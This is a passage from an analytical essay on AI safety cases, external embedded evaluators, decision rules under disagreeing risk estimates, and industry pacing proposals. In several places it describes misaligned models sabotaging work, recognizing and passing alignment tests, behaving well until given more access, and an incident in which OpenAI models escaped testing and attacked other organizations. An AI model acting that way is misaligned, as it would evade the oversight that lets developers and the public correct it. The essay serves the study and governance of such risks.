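The case above depends almost entirely on tests of a finished agent. Feakins and colleagues' main criticism of AI safety cases is that they have this fault. Developers and researchers tend to write them after the system exists, to justify deploying it, and in effect argue that it is safe because nobody has found a problem. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only one step. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system.

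They also find errors in how safety cases are built. In one published sketch, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those tests are enough. Other work proposes a separate safety case for each stage of training, although a choice at one stage can create a danger at another. Feakins and colleagues also suggest that arguments about a company's organization and training culture matter more for more capable systems, whereas one paper implies that they matter only for less capable ones. Their reason is that a more capable and more opaque system depends more on the people around it.

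Engineers know which design choices prevent which engine failures, but AI developers mostly lack the equivalent knowledge about training, so a record of careful training can't replace tests. Starting the safety argument early still helps, because a developer can easily change its training methods before a run and save records that it couldn't reconstruct later. For the coding agent, the company could add a sub-claim that training did not reward sabotage or concealment, supported by a log of the flawed training tasks it found and what it did about them.

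### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The guidelines OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, apply before deployment, to frontier reinforcement learning runs, and include full safety cases as an aspiration. According to a Chinese news summary (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, "OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), the documentation must cover how the developer trains the model to be aligned, contains it, and monitors the run.

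After the training team writes its case, another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents the results in a dissent report. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The dissenter should come from outside the team that wrote the case, though the source's wording could also mean a colleague on the same team.

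Two of the rules take effect during the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert by a set deadline, training pauses automatically. And if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run. The automatic pause is the stronger protection because nobody has to decide to stop. The other rule depends on someone recognizing that a finding undermines the safety case, which is easier if the case lists such findings in advance.

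The required response is the weakest part, because a training team can respond to a dissent report without resolving its objections, and the run can then go ahead unless a leader vetoes it. A better rule would have the dissenter mark each objection as answered or still open, and require any leader who approves the run to explicitly accept each open one.

The guidelines may also have little effect if the company's schedule stays the same. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before OpenAI models escaped from testing and attacked other organizations. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) covers the resignation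 of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for those launches. Robinson blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and thinks staff can't be careful enough when they rush from one launch to the next. OpenAI's response is that it continues to improve both safety and security. As of late September, it was still putting the guidelines into effect.

### How a safety case fails

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably met a hot air duct. He called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had been completed the year before the fire and should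 have identified the danger.

Haddon-Cave found that the people who produced the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise to confirm that assumption. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off on the work without having read BAE's reports.

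He also complained that many military safety cases were so long and obscure that hardly anyone could check them, and that they went out of date as aircraft aged and changed. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which he thought should have been taken as a warning.

AI developers could easily repeat these mistakes. The belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway resembles the belief that a model is probably fine because earlier ones were. The length of safety cases may be a bigger problem for AI than it was for the Nimrod, because a language model can write a thousand pages of plausible safety argument overnight. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents used merely to approve a decision without scrutiny.

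Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases for AI are bad for people's thinking, and would rather have developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but a person whose task is to argue that a system is safe will still tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion, so someone else has to write the opposing report.

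A reviewer can look for some signs of a bad case before studying the technical details:

- The authors can't name a result that would have changed their conclusion.
- Writing the case changed nothing about the model, its safeguards or its permitted uses. It may have come too late to affect anything.
- Hazards carry notes such as "further work required", with no owner or deadline, and the summary doesn't mention them.
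- The tests used an earlier version of the model, or one with less access than the model will have.
- A claim picked at random can't be traced to the original data within a few hours. If this happens with several claims, the case is too long or too disorganized to check.
- The people who signed it can't explain its weakest step.

None of these proves that the model is dangerous. They are reasons to stop relying on the case until its authors have fixed it.

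### Bringing in outside reviewers

Outsiders have less reason to want a launch, but until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss much of the danger. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, and the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

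*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms OpenAI agreed to in November with its four embedded assessors. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

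Apollo Research will have the task closest to attacking a safety case. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests can't provoke models into doing so, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each claim could turn out to be false. The third and fourth complement each other, because a clean record of internal use is good evidence only if an attempt would have been detectable.

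OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the public learns. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

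Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project. Transluce's staff can read safety case documents, transcripts from training and tests, and models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings.

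But the public report can't include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because outsiders could read a favorable report on the released models and never learn that an internal model had done badly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards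 yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff outside the pre-approved list.

Interviews are also less useful if employees are afraid to be candid. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside the company's norms and write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a disputed event. An assessor could check it by asking staff in private, but the pre-approved list makes that harder.

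Anthropic's policy requires reviews of its Risk Reports only in limited circumstances. When it introduced the current version of the policy in February, Anthropic said it would choose reviewers who know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest, and would show them the report with few or no redactions. These are good conditions for judging an argument, but reviewers who see only the report, as METR's did this year, can't discover what was left out of it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access.

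### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

A reviewer who can only read and comment will rarely stop a bad decision. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research warns that outside reviews may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators center each review on trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

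To attack a safety argument, a reviewer needs claims precise enough to be proved wrong, and the data behind them. The reviewer should choose which transcripts to read, because a developer's selection may leave out the worst ones. The reviewer should also be able to run new tests on the exact model the company will use. Private conversations with staff help the reviewer find questions that aren't in the documents.

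The timing of a review matters as much as the reviewer's access. A review that begins after the deployment decision can only improve the next safety case. The developer should deliver the case early enough that the reviewer can run at least one new test and the developer can act on the result before deciding whether to deploy.

The reviewer also has to be free to disagree with the developer. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, helps, but the developer still decides whether to invite the reviewer back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and haven't settled the details. A harsh report could put this kind of continued access at risk, even if nobody says so. A developer could reduce this pressure by agreeing to several reviews in advance or by letting its board choose the reviewers.

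Finally, the reviewer should be able to send objections directly to the people who decide on deployment, who should have to resolve each one or state in writing why they are going ahead anyway. If the decision-makers withhold evidence from the public, the reviewer should at least be free to say that the published evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

An effective objection identifies a claim, explains how it could be false, and proposes a way to find out. For the coding agent, a reviewer might object that the people who caught 196 of 200 sabotaged changes knew they were being tested, and propose repeating the test without telling them and limiting the agent to documentation until the result is in. If they then miss 40 of 200, an agent determined to commit sabotage would have about a 20 percent chance of success, more than twice the tolerable level. The company could then no longer leave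 open whether the agent had recognized its alignment tests.

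## Deciding when the evidence stays ambiguous

A developer can write a good safety case and answer every objection it can, and well-informed people may still disagree. Suppose three reviewers read the same case and have the same access to the model. One puts the chance of harmful misalignment at 0.01 percent, another at 1 percent and a third at 5 percent. They disagree mainly about whether the model could tell it was being tested. Each has reasons, and nobody has shown that any of them is wrong.

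The stakes ratio determines whether this disagreement matters. Under the *B*/(*B* + *L*) rule, a ratio of 10 gives a limit of about 9 percent, which permits deployment under all three estimates. At a ratio of 30 the limit is about 3.2 percent, which rules out deployment only under the estimate of 5 percent. Being outnumbered does not make the reviewer who gave that estimate wrong. At a ratio of 1,000 the limit is about 0.1 percent, which permits deployment only under the lowest estimate. The table shows the expected value of deploying under each estimate, if deploying an aligned model is worth $1 billion. A negative figure means that holding the model back is better.

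| Chance of harmful misalignment | Stakes ratio of 10 | Stakes ratio of 30 | Stakes ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $999 million | $997 million | $900 million |
| 1% | $890 million | $690 million | −$9 billion |
| 5% | $450 million | −$550 million | −$49 billion |
| Average of the three, about 2% | $780 million | $379 million | −$19 billion |

### Averaging the estimates

The average allows deployment at ratios of 10 and 30 but not at 1,000. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, using the average minimizes expected loss. But nobody knows how likely each reviewer is to be right, so equal weights are only a convention here.

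The decision can also depend on how the estimates are averaged. Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the influence of a high outlier. For these three estimates it comes to about 0.4 percent, a fifth of the ordinary average. At a stakes ratio of 100, where the limit is about 1 percent, deployment would be permitted under the geometric mean but not under the ordinary average. A developer that chooses the method after seeing the estimates can often choose one that gives the result it wants.

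A more basic objection is that an average doesn't show how little people know. Three other reviewers might all say 2 percent, each for good reasons, and produce the same average. With the original three, finding out whether the model recognized its tests could raise or lower the average a lot. An executive who sees only "2 percent" has no reason to try to find out.

### Judging by the worst credible estimate

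The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known alternative in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every credible probability and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule explains a common preference that averaging cannot. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever color wins. An even average over the possible mixtures makes the two bets equal, but the maxmin rule favors the first urn because the second might contain no winning balls.

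In the example, the worst estimate is 5 percent, which permits deployment at a ratio of 10 but not at 30 or 1,000.

The worst-case rule, which uses the 5 percent estimate, forbids deployment above a ratio of 19, and averaging forbids it above about 49, so the two rules disagree only between those figures. With three equally weighted estimates, the average is always at least a third of the highest one. At very high stakes, deciding whose estimates count therefore matters more than deciding how to combine them.

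The worst-case rule doesn't always lead to caution either, because it applies to every option, including waiting. Take the ratio of 30, where the loss is $30 billion. Suppose someone argues that if the developer waits, a careless rival has up to a 6 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe, and that deploying would prevent this. The worst case for waiting is then an expected loss of $1.8 billion, compared with $550 million for deploying, so under the rule the developer should deploy. Strong versions of the precautionary principle have the same problem.

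### Requiring more confidence at higher stakes

Brian Hill, a philosopher and decision theorist, proposed a rule between these two in *Confidence and Decision* (2013). In the example, the developer can be fairly confident that the chance is below 6 percent, because that is true on all three estimates, but less confident that it is below 2 percent, which is true on only two. Hill represents these differences in confidence with nested sets of probabilities. The smallest set contains only the best-supported probabilities, and larger sets add less well-supported ones. The higher the stakes, the larger the set the decision-maker has to use.

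Suppose the developer thinks the 1 percent estimate is the best supported. It might require only that estimate to meet the limit when the stakes ratio is below 25, and all three estimates to meet it when the ratio is above 25. This policy permits deployment at a ratio of 10 and forbids it at 30. A boundary of 50 would have permitted deployment at 30. At 1,000 the boundary makes no difference, because even the best-supported estimate is ten times the limit.

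Hill's rule is most useful when somebody gives an outlying estimate. Suppose a fourth reviewer, who has seen only the test scores, estimates 20 percent. The worst-case rule would then forbid deployment at any ratio above 4, including 10. Under Hill's rule, an estimate based on so little evidence would count only when the stakes were very high.

The rule also gives a reason to raise the standard even if the loss and the benefit grow in proportion, so that the stakes ratio stays the same. Hill lets the required confidence depend on what is at stake, which could mean the size of the worst outcome. A much bigger decision could then require that more of the estimates meet the same limit.

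*Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles* (2021), by Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg, applies Hill's idea to hurricane insurance. Insurers use scientific models that disagree about how often hurricanes will strike, and they commonly combine the models into a single weighted average. The paper instead arranges the models' results in nested sets by how much confidence they deserve, and lets the stakes of the contract determine which set the insurer uses. As an invented example, suppose the best-supported models put the yearly chance of losing a $1 million building at 1.2 percent, and the wider set runs up to 1.6 percent. An insurer that judged by the worst figure in the relevant set would need to charge at least $12,000 a year if it covered only that building. If it insured a whole stretch of coast, where one storm could bankrupt it, it would use the wider set and need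 to charge at least $16,000 for each building.

Insurers can at least rank their models using records of past storms. For alignment, a developer would have to rank reviewers by their access, their evidence and the accuracy of their earlier predictions. It would also have to choose the boundaries, which Hill's theory leaves to the decision-maker. A developer could exploit the rule by splitting one large deployment into many low-stakes approvals, so it should measure the stakes of the whole plan.

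### Who can exploit each rule

Anyone who wants to stop a deployment can exploit the worst-case rule by supplying an extreme estimate. Both sides can exploit averaging. Adding a 20 percent estimate to the original three raises the average from 2 to 6.5 percent, which would block deployment at a ratio of 30. If the developer instead commissions three more reviews that each say 0.01 percent, the average falls to 1 percent. Those extra reviews would have no effect under the worst-case rule.

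A developer needs a test for which estimates are credible, whichever rule it uses. A reasonable test would be whether the reviewer had enough access, explained how they reached the figure, and said what evidence would change it. Someone outside the launch team should choose the reviewers before the results are in. An estimate that fails the test can still point to a problem worth investigating.

For high-stakes decisions, Hill's rule seems the best of the three, provided the developer fixes the boundaries in advance. It gives weight to disagreement without letting every outlying opinion block a decision. Hill has also developed a version that lets the decision-maker defer the choice when the estimates in the relevant set disagree, which is often more useful than forcing a yes or a no.

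### What a further test is worth

Suppose the stakes ratio is again 30, and the $1 billion benefit would arrive evenly over the ten months before a better model replaces this one. The developer could spend six weeks repeating its alignment tests while suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested. About 95 percent of aligned models and 20 percent of misaligned ones would pass. The developer would deploy only after a pass, and the delay would cost 15 percent of the benefit. The table assumes that the shorter period of use would not reduce the possible loss.

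| Chance of harmful misalignment | Deploy now | Test first, deploy on a pass | Don't deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $997 million | $807 million | 0 |
| 1% | $690 million | $739 million | 0 |
| 5% | −$550 million | $467 million | 0 |
| Average, about 2% | $379 million | $671 million | 0 |

On the average estimate, testing first is worth $292 million more than deploying at once, and a delay of up to about four and a half months would be worthwhile. Testing also has the best worst case. The reviewer who said 0.01 percent would regard testing as a waste of $190 million, but the other two would prefer it. If the model passes, even the highest estimate falls to about 1.1 percent, well below the limit. The developer doesn't need to settle which rule is right, because both lead to testing.

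Waiting is much less useful if no likely result would change the decision. At a ratio of 1,000, one pass would lower the 1 percent estimate to 0.2 percent and the 5 percent estimate to 1.1 percent, both still above the limit. The 5 percent estimate would need three independent passes to fall below it. The reviewers may also disagree about how many misaligned models would pass the test. If the most worried reviewer thinks 90 percent would, a pass would only lower that reviewer's estimate from 5 percent to 4.7 percent.

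Before running a test, the developer can easily check whether it could change the decision by asking each reviewer to write down what they would believe after a pass and after a failure. If none of the answers crosses the limit, the test isn't worth the delay and the developer needs a different one. The written answers also make it harder for a reviewer to explain away an unwelcome result.

Postponing release also doesn't stop a model from working inside the company, and internal use can be risky too. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, and according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes the company as saying that the risks of internal development and testing grow as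 models become more capable. A developer that postpones release because of a 5 percent estimate should apply the same estimate to the work the model is already doing.

### Narrower uses

A developer can also restrict the deployment to reduce what is at stake. If the restrictions bring the ratio of possible loss to benefit down from 1,000 to 10, deployment is acceptable under all three estimates, and the disagreement between them no longer affects the decision. To do this, the restrictions have to cut the possible loss by much more than they cut the benefit. If they halve the benefit, the possible loss has to fall to one two-hundredth of what it was.

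The restrictions also have to hold against a misaligned model. Suppose full deployment would bring a $1 billion benefit if the model is aligned and a $1 trillion loss if it is misaligned, while a restricted version would bring a $500 million benefit or a $5 billion loss. If a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of escaping the restrictions and doing the full damage, the expected loss from the restricted version rises to $104.5 billion if the model is misaligned. The ratio of loss to benefit is then 209 rather than 10, the limit is about 0.5 percent, and two of the three reviewers would again object.

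Narrowing a model's use therefore works best if the restrictions don't depend on the disputed question. Reviewers who can't agree about a model's aims might still agree that it can't reach the internet from a machine with no network connection. They are less likely to agree that an instruction to the model will restrict it. Limiting a model to internal use can even raise the possible loss, because a company's staff may give it access to training code that no customer could provide.

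### Small, reversible stages

A small first release limits the harm and produces new evidence. Suppose the developer, still at a ratio of 30, starts with 1 percent of the planned use, and monitoring at this scale has an 80 percent chance of detecting a misaligned model. Even on the 5 percent estimate of misalignment, this plan has an expected value of about $640 million, compared with a loss of $550 million for releasing everything at once. Nearly all of the improvement comes from being able to stop the release if monitoring detects misalignment.

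That calculation depends on two assumptions that often fail for misalignment. The first is that 1 percent of the use can do only 1 percent of the harm. This is roughly true if the harm comes from many small errors, but a single copy of a model could sabotage its successor or help someone steal its weights. The second is that a misaligned model would misbehave during the small release. A model that behaves well until it has more access, or until many people depend on it, would pass the first stage and every later stage that was similar.

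The developer also has to be able to reverse a deployment. It can switch off a model running on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights, and switching off a model doesn't undo changes the model has already made to other systems. Before the first stage, the developer should write down what it must observe to expand the deployment, and test the procedure for withdrawing the model. If the results are unclear, the model should stay at its current stage, even if the planned date for the next stage has arrived.

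### Approvals that expire

An approval with an end date requires the developer to make the case for deployment again at regular intervals. If the developer can't, the approval lapses without anyone having to prove that something has gone wrong. This suits ambiguous evidence, because people may learn a lot in three months about whether the optimistic reviewer was right.

European drug regulators do something similar. They can approve a drug on incomplete data if it meets an urgent need, but the approval lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it while it collects the missing evidence. The American case of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows what can happen without an expiry date. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 on the condition that a further trial confirmed the benefit. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until the FDA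 withdrew its approval in 2023. If the approval had lapsed automatically, the manufacturer would have had to justify keeping the drug on sale, rather than the FDA having to justify removing it.

Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes routine. By the end of the first period, customers and employees may rely on the model, so withdrawing it would be more disruptive than at the start. The developer can guard against routine renewal by keeping the previous model available as a replacement and requiring new evidence for each renewal. Three months without an incident would count as evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned model would probably have caused one.

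### When rivals will go ahead anyway

All of these options take time. A company that thinks its rivals won't wait can argue for deploying now because its model adds little risk, since much of the danger will exist whatever the company does.

In the example, suppose the developer accepts the 5 percent estimate but argues that rivals would leave a 4 percent chance of the same catastrophe even if it held back. Deploying would add only one percentage point to the risk. At a stakes ratio of 30, the expected value of deploying changes from a loss of $550 million to a gain of $650 million. The argument for deploying depends entirely on the 4 percent estimate, which may be impossible for anyone outside the company to check.

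This argument is more convincing for misuse than for misalignment. If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker may be able to use another, so one company's caution may prevent little harm. But a rival's misaligned model doesn't make a company's own model any less dangerous, and the risks mostly add up. If five companies each add one percentage point of risk, the total exceeds the 3.2 percent limit even though each company's contribution is well below it.

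#### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic has tried to limit its use of the argument by making three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past its automated-research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
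- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In the most likely case, which falls between the first two, several companies are close together and at least one lacks a strong safety argument. Anthropic has not committed to delay in this case, because one such competitor is enough to release it from the second commitment. It does say it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover.

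If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. Under the policy, Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. When the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval, which is a real check. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who normally decide, also makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy, and so probably has a large say in what counts as a major role.

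The exception for competitors has grown over time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it to a 2023 footnote about an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower, but now it starts from a lower one and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

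Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, were at first critical of the change but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying deployment won't get the same reaction.

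#### Why the argument spreads

OpenAI has a similar exception. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that, under its 2025 framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, one exception can lead to another. If one company relaxes a safeguard because of a rival, a third can cite them both, and the standard can fall without any company having to take responsibility for lowering it.

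A developer that uses marginal risk to justify deployment should have to prove that argument like any other part of its case. It should first publish its estimate of absolute risk. Then it should show which rival is likely to deploy a comparable model and by when, why its own restraint wouldn't influence that rival, and how deploying would make a catastrophe less likely. If reviewers disagree about how dangerous it is to wait, the developer should use the full range of their estimates, as it does for the model's risk. It should also say publicly what agreement would lead it to stop, because a company that would continue even if its rivals stopped has some other reason for deploying.

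### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A common rule would remove the argument because it would bind rivals too. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared standards existed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

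In November he made a more specific proposal, described in Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would promise not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. OpenAI's published scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models.

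On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold is, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

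A shared limit on perplexity would be easier to check than competing claims about safety. But perplexity measures capability, so staying within the limit is no evidence that a model is aligned. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishes the company's own scores. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, and later reinforcement learning can add dangerous skills without changing the score.

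Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but not as good as other proposals. They list the difficulties Pachocki acknowledged, including that scores are hard to compare between companies. They add that developers could game the measure, but less easily than a requirement to write a viable safety case. The comparison with safety cases seems right. A number that developers can't easily dispute helps to stop a race, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards justify raising the limit, and the three reviewers could disagree about that as they did about the model.

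### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei published his outline on the same day as OpenAI's post and would have governments enforce the rules. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), developers would have to assess every frontier model when it starts training or internal use. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for dangers including loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, thinks this comes close to requiring a license to train.

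Amodei earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security, because this rewards companies for making models safer and not just for slowing down. This approach would put the burden of proof on the developer before training, earlier than most existing law does.

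Amodei also wants a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one. As Parekh notes, he proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. The six-week test in the example would fit only into the longer period. When any fixed wait ends, the developer can start using the model for this work unless somebody objects, whatever the tests have shown. An expiring approval avoids this weakness. A better rule would make the wait a minimum and require the developer to show what it had learned.

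Anthropic's other voluntary step was a bigger sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Together, the two pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any delay impossible, though neither shows how long a company would hold out if its rivals kept going.

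#### Critics of the proposals

Some critics think the proposals would mostly help the companies making them. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), Thompson allows that the calls may be sincere but thinks a slower pace would also help the leading companies strategically. These are good reasons for someone other than the companies to write and enforce the rules, but they don't show that the rules are unnecessary, since a company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public.

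Others think the plan asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so the United States couldn't do it alone. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the claim about safety more than he argues for it.

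Much of this dispute is about how long it would take to resolve the ambiguity. If a few months of testing could get the three reviewers to agree, waiting periods and thresholds within one country might be enough. If it would take ten years, a domestic rule would eventually face the same argument about rivals, with another country as the rival.

There is also the practical objection that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would involve. Leicht (2026) raises it in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer one of the more concrete plans. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would verify the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that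 a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, and they think that delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

Amodei's objection to such caps is fair, because they give a company no credit for making its models safer. But an auditor can measure computing power without knowing whether a model is aligned, while the threshold Amodei prefers requires an agency to judge whether it is. If the agency's experts disagreed as the three reviewers did, the law would need to specify in advance which estimates have to meet the limit and what happens to the model while they disagree.

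## How published release decisions applied a standard

Between February and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published their reasons for thinking a new model was safe enough to use. For each decision, a reviewer can ask what the company claimed about misalignment, how good its evidence was, who approved the decision, and what result would have stopped it.

### Anthropic's February report

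Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy in February. The report covers all the company's models, including those used only internally, but focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the most capable of them. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

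The summary of findings gives no probability for any of these phrases. Anthropic did roughly estimate the size of the harm, saying that the sabotage it worries about most could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. But without a probability, nobody can calculate the expected loss or compare it with the benefit.

Anthropic also gave two reference points for how likely sabotage is. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. Opus 4.6 was between the two. Anthropic used it for research, training and security, sometimes with no human operator, and it could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though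 not with full reliability.

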